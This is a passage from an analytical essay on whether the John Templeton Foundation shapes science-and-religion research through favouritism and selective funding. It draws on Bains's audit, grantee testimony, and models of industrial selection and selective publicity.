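Supporters of intelligent design saw the foundation's conduct as punishment. In 2009 the Discovery Institute accused the foundation of keeping them out of a conference on evolution in Rome, which the foundation was funding and the Vatican was backing. The organiser answered that intelligent design was not a scientific, theological or philosophical perspective. Outsiders can't tell whether a funder has cut off researchers because their work is poor or because they have become an embarrassment, and both reasons applied here.

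### The cases nobody can see

Newspapers covered both cases, and a foundation may behave better when reporters are watching. In a similar but less publicized case, John Martin Fischer, whose immortality project the foundation funded, and his colleague Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin concluded that near-death experiences probably have physical explanations. Fischer did not believe in an afterlife, so the foundation cannot have been counting on him to find one.

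There is no public list of the proposals the foundation turned down, and some may have come from researchers whose earlier findings had disappointed it. To test whether the foundation penalizes such researchers, someone could take a large sample of past grantees and have judges rate each result as welcome or unwelcome to the foundation, without knowing who was funded again. Grantees with welcome results could then be compared with the rest on how often they received another grant. Equal rates would be good evidence that the foundation does not penalize researchers for unwelcome results. They would not show that researchers were free to choose their questions, because applicants may have learned to avoid the ones most likely to disappoint the foundation.

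## Audits and testimony: who was chosen and what recipients say

A foundation that publishes every result it pays for can still give its grants and prizes to friends. In 2011 Sunny Bains, a science journalist at Imperial College London, accused the John Templeton Foundation of favouritism in *Questioning the Integrity of the John Templeton Foundation*, a 23-page commentary in the journal *Evolutionary Psychology*. Recipients of the foundation's money mostly describe it more kindly. Both accounts could be true, because Bains was asking whom the foundation picks and the recipients are describing how it treats people after picking them.

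### The audit and its sponsor

Project Reason, an organisation that the atheist author Sam Harris founded in 2007 to promote secularism, hired Bains to investigate the foundation and "build a case against it", according to Type Investigations. Richard Dawkins and Jerry Coyne were on Project Reason's advisory board. Coyne disclosed his role when he recommended Bains's work in *So you think you knew Templeton* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011).

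Before Project Reason hired her, Bains (2005) had warned in *Thin end of generous wedge* that the foundation's money was bringing religion into British science. The foundation was giving £1 million to an Oxford centre that would study how belief affects the brain, and she knew of no news report that had asked about the donor's religious aims. If a "McDonald's Foundation" paid for research on fast food, she wrote, people might expect questions. Project Reason therefore hired someone whose conclusions it could have guessed, and it had no need to tell her what to write. Her evidence still has to be judged on its merits, but critics accuse the foundation of choosing scholars in the same way.

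She made five charges:

1. The foundation began as an openly religious organisation. It has since rewritten its aims to seem more open-minded, but its activities have stayed much the same.
2. Its structure and its prizes seem "rife with cronyism".
3. Its own advisers and grantees supplied a disproportionate share of the answers in its "Big Questions" advertisements on scientific subjects, although the advertisements implied a balanced range of opinion.
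4. It pays prestigious organisations to run its activities, and the participants or audience often do not know where the money comes from.
5. The foundation and Jack Templeton have a history of funding groups and activities that people could regard as anti-science, particularly on climate change and stem cells.

Bains's claim about the wording is well supported, since the wording changed a great deal while the charter did not. Her other charges needed more research than she did. Orzel (2011), in *Links for 2011-03-07*, quotes a critic who thought she might well be right about the foundation but found the article unconvincing. It contained no interviews with staff or grantees and no study of financial records, letters or grant decisions. The critic said the investigation looked like "a careful examination of Google results". Bains probably couldn't have obtained some of that evidence, because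 a private foundation need not open its files to a hostile journalist, but she could have interviewed grantees.

The psychologist Robert Kurzban had expected to agree with Bains, but he wrote in *About the Templeton Foundation*, a post on the blog of Evolutionary Psychology, the journal that published her article, that the article had made him more likely to apply for a Templeton grant. He noticed that she gave no source for her claim that the foundation's reports list people who took part in its events unknowingly. He also thought the money for anti-science causes came from Jack Templeton personally.

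Kurzban was only partly right about that money. Type Investigations reports that the foundation itself gave the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, more than $1 million between 2005 and 2008. It gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to the Atlas Economic Research Foundation and the Acton Institute, which Type Investigations accuses of helping to distort the scientific consensus on global warming. Free enterprise was one of the founder's causes, so these grants may have had nothing to do with climate.

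### Ties to the foundation before the prize

The charge of cronyism rests partly on who won the Templeton Prize. In 2010, before Bains had published, Type Investigations reported her finding that more than half of the previous dozen winners had a connection to the foundation before they won. Board members were also doing well at getting grants and speaking engagements.

At least seven of the twelve winners, then, had earlier ties. Whether this suggests favouritism depends on how common such ties were among the plausible candidates. If half of the candidates had ties and the judges ignored them, seven or more of the twelve winners would have ties about 39 per cent of the time. That figure falls to about 4 per cent if only 30 per cent of the candidates had ties, and to 0.4 per cent if 20 per cent did. The count could therefore be unremarkable or quite damning, but nobody seems to have worked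 out what share of the candidates had ties.

Ties to the foundation may have been common. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci turned down a book because an academic press was producing the series jointly with the foundation. Pigliucci (2011) describes explaining this at dinner a few nights later to four colleagues who had just been on a panel with him, three of whom turned out to have Templeton funding. Four people are a tiny sample, and as far as anyone knows they weren't candidates for the prize. But if three quarters of the candidates had similar ties, we would expect about nine of the twelve winners to have them even without favouritism.

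The prize's shift from religious figures to scientists would also have raised the number of winners with ties to the foundation, even if the judges had known nothing about those ties. The foundation was inviting scientists who wrote about religion to its seminars and paying them to do research.

A "connection" can also mean very little. The cosmologist John Barrow spoke at the foundation's first seminars for journalists at Cambridge in the summer of 2005 and won the prize the next year. According to Horgan's *The Templeton Foundation* (2006), Simon Conway Morris, the 2026 winner, spoke there too and was already an adviser to the foundation. A count that includes both men gives a talk the same weight as an advisory post, and an advisory post held twenty years before the prize the same weight as a current one. Counting only serving trustees and advisers would give a lower figure that is harder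 to dismiss.

Some ties come after the prize. Arizona State University's *John Templeton Foundation* lists the physicist Paul Davies as the 1995 winner, and he was a trustee in 2010. Past winners are also among the members who guard the founder's purposes. These later ties don't affect Bains's figure, which covers only ties that came before the award.

Outside judges offer some protection against favouritism. The Templeton Prize lists the Dalai Lama, Margaret Thatcher and the former American presidents Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush among its past judges. They had few friends among scientist-theologians whom they might have favoured. But they probably also knew little about the subject, so they would have depended on whoever prepared the list of names.

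### Peacocke and Polkinghorne

Arthur Peacocke won the Templeton Prize in 2001 and John Polkinghorne in 2002. Both advised the foundation and served as trustees, so the awards look like a board rewarding its own members.

They were also obvious candidates. Peacocke was a biochemist and Polkinghorne a physicist, both had become Anglican priests, and both had written well-known books on science and theology before the foundation existed. Jordan shows how much Templeton took from them. Templeton's contrast between an old and a new picture of nature follows one Peacocke drew in 1979. His account of chance relies on Polkinghorne, and he quotes the biologist Jacques Monod second-hand from one of Polkinghorne's books.

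Either their expertise or Templeton's admiration for them could therefore explain both the posts and the prizes. Thomas Torrance, another writer Templeton drew on, won the prize in 1978, nine years before the foundation existed, so a scholar Templeton admired evidently did not need a post there to win.

Looking at the people who didn't win would make favouritism easier to detect. If equally distinguished scholars without posts at the foundation waited longer for the prize, or never got it, the posts probably helped. Someone could test this by asking specialists with no Templeton connections to list the field's leading figures in 2000, then checking whether those with foundation posts won more often than the rest.

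An organisation that gives its largest prize to its own trustees has a conflict of interest and invites suspicion, even when they deserve the prize. It could avoid most of the problem by making trustees ineligible until some years after they leave.

Grants raise the same issue, and the overlap is easier to document. Jeffrey Schloss was a trustee while taking part in a $10 million Templeton project on evolutionary biology at Harvard. The charter entitles the chief executives of Atlas and the Acton Institute to be members of the foundation, which was also funding both organisations. Whether these overlaps were a problem depends on whether the insiders stayed out of the decisions that benefited them, which minutes of the meetings would show.

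Kurzban was not much troubled by any of this. He had sat on panels for the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funders of basic science and medical research, and thought scientists there also steered money to their friends. He considered that worse because the money was public. His comparison is a fair reply to anyone who singles out Templeton. But the same amount of favouritism does more damage where one funder dominates, because a scholar of science and religion whom that funder dislikes often can't apply elsewhere, as a biologist usually can.

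### Who answers the Big Questions

Kurzban also defended the advertisements, arguing that whoever pays for an advertisement can choose who appears in it. That is true, but Bains objected that readers would mistake the foundation's choice for a cross-section of scientific opinion. She argued that the advertisements hid how many leading scientists are atheists. This charge is easier to test than the one about the prize, because comparing the answers in the advertisements with existing surveys of scientists' religious beliefs would show how far the selection was skewed.

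The science writer John Horgan, one of the ten journalists at Cambridge in 2005, made a similar count. The speakers were twelve Christians, three agnostics, a Jew, a deist and Richard Dawkins. Only Dawkins attacked religious belief as irrational and incompatible with science. Horgan writes that Dawkins's presence helped convince the fellows that the programme was legitimate. A single strong critic can therefore make a programme look balanced even when the other speakers lean heavily the other way.

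He was still a real critic, though. At least one of the fellows told Horgan that Dawkins had shaken his faith.

### "No coercion, no corruption"

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, neither of them religious, both told Type Investigations that Templeton money came with no strings attached. "No coercion, no corruption," Haidt said. Sean Carroll, a physicist who declines direct grants from the foundation, writes in *On Templeton* (Preposterous Universe, 2013) that plenty of recipients swear they never felt pressure to be friendly to religion, and that there was "little hard evidence" of the foundation steering their work. Carroll thinks the foundation is badly wrong about science and religion, so he had no motive to go easy on it.

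Grantees' testimony is good evidence about pressure on them, because they know whether anyone asked them to change a conclusion, and some would surely have complained if it happened often. But they may keep quiet because they want another grant or don't want to admit that they gave in. They also don't know who else applied or why the foundation preferred them.

An atheist writer defends grantees like Haidt in the blog post *Thoughts on the Templeton Foundation*. He points out that Haidt used the money for ordinary research on positive emotions and Günter Wagner, a Yale biologist, used his to study the genetics of complex organisms. A reader replied that Haidt's and Wilson's research was already "well aligned with Templeton's goals", and asked whether the foundation would ever pay for a study showing that religion does harm. The prayer trial doesn't answer this, because its researchers had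 hoped to find a benefit.

The reader was describing a selection effect, which could occur even if everything Haidt said is true. Leiter (2010) made a similar point in an online discussion of Alfred Mele's grant for work on free will. He took the claim to be that the foundation preferred certain projects partly on ideological grounds, "which must surely be right". He did not think anyone had accused philosophers of adopting views to get funding.

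### Two journalists and a quiet conference

Horgan gives the most explicit testimony against the "no strings" claim. His fellowship paid him $15,000 plus all his expenses. He says a foundation official told the fellows that the programme had cost more than $1 million and that the foundation wanted articles on science and religion in return. At dinner one evening, he told her that he did not want science and religion reconciled and hoped people would one day give up religion. She replied that anyone who felt that way should have turned down the fellowship.

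That is weak evidence of pressure. She spoke after he had received the award, and he later published the story in The Chronicle of Higher Education. Templeton publications had also paid him $8,800 for three articles, so the foundation's money had not silenced him. But a younger journalist who hoped for more of this work might have taken the hint.

Horgan's account of a 2003 conference at Stanford is more worrying. The foundation had paid for neuroscientists and religious figures to discuss human nature, but each side listened politely and hardly commented on what the other said. Several non-religious scientists told him privately that they had not wanted to offend the religious speakers or their Templeton hosts. Some of this may have been ordinary good manners, and others in their position spoke freely. At another conference with foundation money, the physicist Steven Weinberg said he favoured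 a dialogue between science and religion, "but not a constructive dialogue". Still, the scientists at Stanford could have truthfully told a survey that nobody had pressured them.

Rod Dreher, a conservative columnist, was delighted with the same fellowship programme. He said it had opened his mind to science, and in September 2009 he encouraged others to apply. Two months later he announced that he was joining the foundation as its director of publications, as Coyne recounts in Edge's *Rod Dreher and the Templeton “bribe”*. Dreher may have been sincere, and liking the programme is a natural reason to want to work for the foundation. But readers of his recommendation would have wanted to know whether he was already discussing the job.

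### The science of Godly love

Testimony about pressure leaves out what researchers already wanted to study, as Margaret Poloma's career shows. Poloma, a sociologist who had worked at the University of Akron since 1970, was an authority on Pentecostalism. She also wanted to study prayer and to "see God as an actor", which went against the habits of her discipline. She told Type Investigations that she had felt as if she were "swimming alone upstream".

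In the early 1990s she found an ally in David Larson, the psychiatrist whose institute the foundation was funding. He took her to a Templeton conference in 1995, where she met the bioethicist Stephen Post, and the two began to receive grants. By 2007 she was co-director of the Flame of Love Project and felt that she was "soaring like an eagle". The foundation gave the project $2.3 million to build an interdisciplinary science of Godly love.

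The money doesn't seem to have changed her beliefs, since she had wanted to do this research for decades. Without it, as a tenured professor with a long list of publications, she could have gone on studying Pentecostals, but she could not have paid other scholars to study Godly love.

Anthea Butler, a historian of Pentecostalism at the University of Pennsylvania, saw the effect from outside. She said that when Poloma's call for proposals came out, nobody in the field could work out "what the hell she was talking about", but many applied anyway. In Butler's view, Poloma had gone from outsider to someone who could "set the terms of discussion". Butler's account is more useful for judging agenda capture than anything a grantee can say about pressure, because it describes how a whole group of scholars responded to the money. But it is still one person's impression, and she did not say how many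 applied, or whether they changed their research or only how they described it.

One winner, Mark Cartledge, did a little of both. He received $150,000 for two years, according to the University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Academic Investigates Godly Love in America*, to survey members and pastors of the Church of God, a large Pentecostal denomination based in Tennessee. The study would develop his earlier scale for measuring socialisation and test measures of Godly love. He had studied charismatic Christians before, so the grant probably added a new concept to a familiar kind of research. His was one of five awards. Candy Gunther Brown's was the same size, and if the other three were too, the five came to $750,000, or about a third of the overall project's budget.

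### A trustee's admission and the people who refuse

Schloss, who had received money from the foundation and helped to govern it, told Type Investigations that without the foundation "there'd be a bit less accommodationist fluff" that proposes to integrate science and religion at the expense of rigour. Accommodationism is critics' name for the view that science and religion are compatible, and they often say that the foundation pays for weak work supporting it. Schloss had reason to deny this, so his admission is more credible than the same remark from Coyne would be. But he conceded only "a bit less" fluff, and he didn't estimate how much good work would also disappear.

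People who refuse the money are free to criticise the foundation, but they aren't typical of the people it might have funded. Most can do without the money, and they usually distrusted the foundation already. They can explain why they refused, but they don't know how it would have treated them. The foundation can still fund research on the ideas of a scholar who refuses its money. In 2008 Pigliucci helped to organise the meeting in Austria that launched the extended evolutionary synthesis as a movement, and eight years later the foundation made a large grant to test it.

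### Surveys that would do better

The closest thing to a systematic study of Templeton grantees is *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age* (Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller, 2025), which is about that movement. It draws on interviews of two to three hours each with 14 of the movement's supporters, some of whom worked on the Templeton project, and on informal conversations with younger scientists at conferences. The supporters said gene-centred biology had taken most of the funding and prestige, which helps explain why they turned to an unusual source. They also complained that other biologists were hostile, and thought the attacks were making it harder to attract young researchers.

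Veigl and colleagues were studying how the movement defends its credibility, so they had little reason to ask whether the foundation interfered. All 14 interviewees had tenure and supported the movement. They were unlikely to need the foundation's approval to keep their jobs, and the foundation had not turned them down for their beliefs.

Other foundations have commissioned surveys that would reveal more. In 2014 the Hilton Foundation paid the Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research organisation, to survey its grantees in confidence and compare their answers with those of other foundations' grantees, according to the foundation's *2015 Grantee Perception Report* (2015). Confidentiality makes it safer to complain, and the comparison supplies a base rate. If one in ten Templeton grantees said they had felt pressure to change a project, that would be far above a usual rate of one in a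 hundred but slightly below a usual rate of one in eight.

The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) covers applicants as well as grantees. A similar survey for Templeton could ask the people behind the 339 proposals it did not fund in 2001 what became of their research. Templeton does not appear to have published one. Such a survey would still miss scholars who never applied because they expected a refusal or disliked the donor. To find them, someone would have to survey a whole profession, such as all members of a society for the sociology of religion, and ask who had thought about applying and how they had changed their plans to improve their chances.

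## Models of how selective funding changes a field without corrupting anyone

Even if Templeton put no conditions on its grants, its choice of whom to fund could have moved the field towards the foundation's view. In *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), the philosophers Holman and Bruner describe when this can happen. Researchers must start out with different methods, the field must reward productive people, and the funder must be free to pick whom it supports. They call the process industrial selection because their main example comes from the drug industry.

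### The heart drugs

Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so drugs that suppressed arrhythmias seemed likely to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this in 1979, warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. Cardiologists around him gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged them by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged a drug by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. Testing for that took days or weeks and cost far less than waiting years to count deaths.

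Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended, but the organisers did not give them prominent roles. Industry money helped the enthusiasts publish many papers, and they later wrote textbooks and sat on the agency's advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were also using the quicker measure.

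In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet the companies had found people whose honest views suited them. Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth had recommended the same methods before he worked with industry, and that industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

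Winkle's story fits this account less well. He started with industry funding, but when he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Nobody asked him to change his findings, so this still counts as selection. But other cardiologists could see what had happened to him and avoid similar work to protect their own funding, which would be ordinary pressure. Real cases probably involve both selection and pressure, but a simulation can separate them.

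### The simulation

Holman and Bruner simulated communities of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and treatment B 45 per cent, but the researchers don't know this. In the heart case, B is the drug and A is leaving the patient alone. Each round, researchers use the treatment they think is better, then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.

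This much comes from an earlier model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Holman and Bruner added four things:

1. Researchers use different methods, so the same treatment has a different success rate in different hands. Someone who counts a steady heartbeat as a success will record more successes for the drug than someone who counts survivors.
2. Some researchers are more productive than others. At the start, each runs between 50 and 100 trials a round.
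3. In each round there is a 2 per cent chance that one researcher leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs but copies an existing researcher's method, and is more likely to copy someone who runs many trials.
4. A funder pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes B look better than it is by more than a set margin, such as three percentage points.

Suppose two researchers each run 75 trials and one gets money for another 100. Newcomers become more than twice as likely to copy the funded researcher as the other. The funded researcher's method spreads, and the shared evidence begins to favour B, even though the funder never directly changes anyone's beliefs or data.

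Communities whose researchers used different methods often settled on the worse treatment even without a funder. Funding made this more likely, and larger grants made it more likely still. When all the researchers used the same method, the funder had no effect because it had no reason to favor one researcher over another.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder, which supported anyone who ran enough trials. This seemingly neutral rule made the bias worse, because industry money had helped some researchers run enough trials to qualify for public money too. The community did much better when the public funder ignored trials that industry had paid for. The heart researchers' careers suggest that the same thing can happen outside the simulation, since many of those with industry money also had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

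A contribution on idealised models to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* treats this result as a counterexample to the common belief that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. One counterexample can refute a general rule, but it doesn't show how often selection happens or how strong it is. The results of simulations like this can also depend heavily on their assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes that the best-known finding from Zollman's model, that scientists can do better by communicating less, holds only when the problem is hard. Holman and Bruner found the same general pattern in sparse and dense networks, but they report figures only for communities of 20 people.

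### Choosing which results people hear about

A funder can also change what outsiders believe about a field without changing the field itself. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a model of this based on the tobacco industry, which sent doctors and journalists genuine studies that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In the model, scientists test a new treatment that is better than the old one. Policy makers, who start out sceptical, hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist who passes on only the results that make the new treatment look worse.

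The propagandist can mislead policy makers using only real studies. Suppose the old treatment works half the time, the new one works 55 per cent of the time, and each study has ten patients. By chance, about 26 per cent of honest studies will record fewer than five successes, suggesting that the new treatment is worse. If 20 scientists each run one such study a round, the propagandist will have about five of these to circulate each round. In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the correct conclusion while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

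Policy makers were harder to mislead if they listened to more scientists, if the new treatment was much better, or if the studies were large. But adding scientists to the field didn't reliably help, because a bigger field also gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who runs studies and hides the unwelcome ones. The best strategy was to make the studies tiny. A thousand studies of one patient each would produce about 450 in which the new treatment failed, and the propagandist could publish only those, while a single study of a thousand patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment.

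The Templeton Foundation could do this through its magazines and advertisements. It paid to place articles on the benefits of religion, which fits the pattern, but its openness about the failed prayer trial counts against it. A fairer test would take all the studies the foundation funded on one subject, such as forgiveness, and check whether those it publicised had more favourable results than the rest.

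Selection and selective publicity can also reinforce each other. A funder that has increased the number of researchers using methods it favours will have more favourable results to publicise.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to show how selection adds up over time. Half the researchers in a field start with one approach and half with another. Each round, the approach that the funder prefers grows faster than the other by a factor *r*, which multiplies the odds in its favour by *r*. Let

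*r* = 1 + *f* × *b*

where *f* is the funder's share of the field's money and *b* is the strength of its preference. If *b* is 0.3, a funder that supplied all the money would make its favoured approach grow 30 per cent faster than the other each round. Everyone else's money is neutral.

If a funder provides 70 per cent of the money, *r* is 1.21, and ten rounds move the odds from 1 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1, so about 87 per cent of researchers use the favoured approach. If it provides 10 per cent, *r* is 1.03, the odds reach 1.34 to 1, and the share is about 57 per cent. If a round is a three-year grant, the larger funder takes thirty years to bring the share to 87 per cent, and the smaller one would take nearly two centuries.

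This is a simple version of replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how one type spreads at the expense of another. Turnover in Holman and Bruner's simulation behaves much the same way when the community is large.

The table gives the favoured approach's share after ten rounds for other values.

| Funder's share of the money | Weak preference (*b* = 0.1) | Moderate preference (*b* = 0.3) | Strong preference (*b* = 0.6) |
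|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 57% | 64% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% | 90% |
| 70% | 66% | 87% | 97% |

A funder with 70 per cent of the money and a weak preference changes the field slightly more than a funder with 10 per cent and a preference six times as strong. The formula treats *f* and *b* alike, but people who argue about Templeton mostly argue about *b*, meaning how religious the founder was and how closely his staff followed his wishes. A dominant funder's preference can be too mild to notice in any one decision. An *r* of 1.21 means roughly eleven new people on one side for every nine on the other, a difference that would look unremarkable in a single year's grants.

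*f* is hard to estimate for a real field because it depends on which money counts. For American philosophy, *f* is about 0.9 if only grants from the foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities count, and a preference of 0.3 would bring the favoured approach's share to 91 per cent. If university salaries count too, *f* might be 0.02, and the same preference would bring the share to just over 51 per cent. Which estimate is right depends on whether an approach spreads mainly through permanent teaching jobs or through grant-funded conferences and postdoctoral posts.

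### When the funder wants a topic

Drug companies want a particular result, whereas the Templeton Foundation more often wanted a particular question studied, and many of its grantees could answer as they liked. But a funder can also change a field by choosing which topics to support. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. Weatherall and colleagues stress that his methods were sound. His work was useful to the industry because it drew attention to a cause of cancer other than smoking.

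O'Connor and Freeborn (2025), in *Industrial Distraction*, show that accurate research of this kind can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Their example is sneezing, which can come from a cold or from pollen. Someone who starts sneezing should think a cold more likely. If they then learn the pollen count is high, they should think a cold less likely again, because pollen may explain the sneezing. Similarly, the good research Coca-Cola funded on exercise and obesity can lead people to blame sugary drinks less.

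Research on religion and health could have a similar effect. If churchgoers live longer, the reason might be their faith or seeing their friends every week. A funder that paid for many sound studies of faith and few of friendship could lead readers to give faith too much of the credit. O'Connor and Freeborn write about companies that distract people on purpose, but a sincere funder would have the same effect on readers.

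Funding a topic can also change the balance of opinion in a profession, even if the donor doesn't care what anyone concludes. Suppose ten of a profession's 100 philosophers work on immortality. Six of those ten believe in God, as do 18 of the other 90, for a total of 24 believers. A donor then funds more work on immortality, and over time the ten become 30 while the profession stays the same size. If the share of believers in each group stays the same, there will be 18 among the 30 and 14 among the other 70. That makes 32 believers, a third more than before.

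The heart drugs also differ from much of science and religion because cardiologists could eventually expose the mistake by counting deaths. The prayer trial similarly tested one claim about religion, but nobody can run a trial on whether God acts through chance. If selection spreads a mistaken view on such a question, the field may have no way of finding out.

### What might push back

The simulation and the worked example both assume that researchers don't change their approach to get money. If many of them did, the foundation could change a field by converting researchers as well as by selecting them. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how NIH-funded scientists responded to calls for research on particular subjects. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. According to the American Economic Association's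 *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists cared far more about whether a call resembled their earlier work than about how much money it offered.

This evidence from biomedicine supports the idea that funders mostly select people who already do the work the funders want. But changing direction in biomedicine may require new equipment and staff, while a philosopher who moves from free will to immortality mainly has to read different books. Researchers in the humanities may therefore be more likely to change topics for funding.

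Selective funding changes a field less when rejected applicants can find money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* compared successful and unsuccessful applicants to the NIH between 1980 and 2000, and found that a standard research grant led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. One possible reason is that the rejected applicants found other funding. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a grant of 20 extra trials raises a typical researcher's output by about 27 per cent, which looks too high for a field with many funders but may be more realistic for science and religion.

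Hiring from outside would also limit the effect. Suppose a tenth of the posts in every round of the worked example go to outsiders, who are split evenly between the two approaches. With the funder supplying 70 per cent of the money, the favoured approach would reach 74 per cent after ten rounds instead of 87, and would never exceed about 78. A theology department that hires from other Templeton-funded centres gets much less of this protection than a biology department that hires from the whole discipline.

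Peer review is a less reliable protection than it seems. Reviewers who reward long publication lists repeat the mistake of the public funder in the simulation, which amplified the bias by treating industry-funded output as merit. Reviewers trained in a field that has already shifted may also prefer the field's usual approach. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns that if competition for grants makes a community's views more alike, its members become more prone to confirmation bias and blind spots. Reviewers could apply Holman and Bruner's remedy by ignoring an applicant's Templeton-funded publications, but that would be harsh on young scholars who had nowhere else to apply.

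Unlike the company in the simulation, funders can also change their minds. Templeton's rules made this difficult, though the staff have changed their programmes many times. In the worked example, if the funder becomes neutral after ten rounds, the favoured approach stays at 87 per cent, because nothing in the formula lowers it. Only outside hiring or money for the other approach would do that. If real fields are similar, some of Templeton's effects could outlast the preferences that caused them.

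### Testing the model on science and religion

The best evidence would come from comparing what scholars wrote before and after their first Templeton grant with what rejected applicants wrote over the same period. If the foundation influences the field mainly through selection, successful applicants should already have been closer to its outlook than rejected ones, and the grant should not have changed their views. If their views moved towards the foundation's afterwards, and those of rejected applicants did not, the grants were changing views as well as selecting for them.

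Researchers could next test whether newcomers copy the people with grants by tracing the doctoral students of funded and unfunded supervisors, recording which students found academic posts and which kept their supervisors' approach. If funded supervisors trained no more future professors than unfunded ones, or if their students dropped their approach, the model would lack the step that makes the effects of funding last.

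Research on social media offers a template for part of this work. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that selective funding can shape that field for a long time, because money leads to publications and publications lead to prestigious posts. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals for author ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. Half the papers had at least one author with recent ties, although only 21 per cent of authors had any ties. The best-connected tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total years of funding and collaboration.

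Of the academic editors who handled the papers, 34 per cent had company ties. Such ties were unusually common in research on people who share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out scientists who were already prominent. The companies also control much of the data, so some scientists may work with them more for access to it than for money.

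Someone could make the same count for *Zygon* and *Theology and Science*, using the dates of grants and appointments to see which came first. They would need to look beyond public lists of grants. In the social media study, public sources revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Templeton money that reached scholars through an intermediary, as the course awards did, would be just as easy to miss.

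The model also predicts bigger changes in fields where the foundation supplies more of the money. The cognitive science of religion had European public funding as well as Templeton grants, while philosophers working on immortality had few other large funders. If the foundation's preferences were about equally strong in both fields, the approaches it favoured should have spread more among the philosophers. If they spread just as much in the cognitive science of religion, or among scholars who never took the money, a broader intellectual trend would explain the change better than selective funding.

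## Acceptance and refusal by scientific institutions

A field's legitimacy depends on people outside it. Many of them will never apply for a Templeton grant, but they can influence whether their university or learned society accepts the foundation's money. In the 2000s, some prominent scientists campaigned against accepting it. They succeeded at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, but other leading institutions continued to take the money.

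### The charge of borrowed respectability

The British philosopher A. C. Grayling told Type Investigations that the foundation was "borrowing respectability from science for religion". Philadelphia Magazine's *Science and Religion Have Never Been More at Odds* (2020) quotes Daniel Dennett making the same charge through a comparison. He imagined an art collector who buys excellent paintings and exhibits them alongside a few pieces by his brother. Hanging next to a Cézanne makes the brother look like a better painter than he is.

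Between 2006 and 2009 the foundation gave the physicist Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, $8.8 million to set up the Foundational Questions Institute. The institute pays first-rate scientists to work on basic problems about time, space and the origin of the universe. Because the same foundation also pays for research on "spiritual information", readers may assume that both meet the same standard, even if nobody has acted dishonestly. That assumption could be more misleading when the physics is better.

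Harold Kroto, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought the foundation was using universities in the same way. In Cherwell's *Nobel laureate condemns God study funded by US Christian* (2008), he attacked its £1.9 million grant for the Oxford project on cognition, religion and theology that Wiebe also criticised. Kroto said the foundation wanted Oxford's reputation to give its initiatives "some apparent semblance of scientific credibility".

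Sean Carroll told the same student newspaper that the foundation was "sincere but misguided". He thought it found people who already agreed with it and raised their profile with large grants, rather than paying people to say things they didn't believe. Holman and Bruner described much the same process in their model of industrial selection, published nine years later.

Lawrence Krauss, another critic of the foundation, has argued that science cannot necessarily disprove the existence of God. So a scientist can object to the foundation's use of science without claiming that science has refuted religion. Richard Dawkins, who is more hostile to religion, criticized the astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, for accepting the Templeton Prize in 2011. He told The Independent, "That will look great on Templeton's CV. Not so good on Martin's."

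Templeton's 1995 memo about the elite is good evidence that the foundation wanted prestige to spread in this way. The evidence that it worked is much weaker. Dennett once debated astrologers and was dismayed that this made astrology seem more respectable to people in the audience, but that is one anecdote about a different subject. Researchers could test the effect directly by showing people an account of the foundation's spiritual research, telling a random half of them that the foundation also funds Harvard astronomers, and comparing how much each half trusts the research.

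The charge also assumes that theology has little scholarly respectability of its own. People who consider theology a serious discipline won't find it odd to see a theologian beside a physicist. But they should still judge the theologian's work separately, and a shared sponsor could make that harder.

### Peer review and the public good

The foundation replies that its projects go through careful peer review and that its partners are institutions of high integrity. Michael Murray, then a vice president, told Type Investigations that the foundation aimed for theology and philosophy that were "scientifically informed" and science that was "conceptually rigorous and clear". Another official, Gary Rosen, told Cherwell that the foundation was interested only in the quality of researchers' work, not their religious beliefs. Oxford added that donors could not influence how the research was conducted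 or what it found.

These are good answers to the claim that the foundation corrupts research, but they don't answer Dennett, who grants in his comparison that the collector owns some excellent paintings. Careful peer review should produce better work, and better work gives the foundation more respectability by association.

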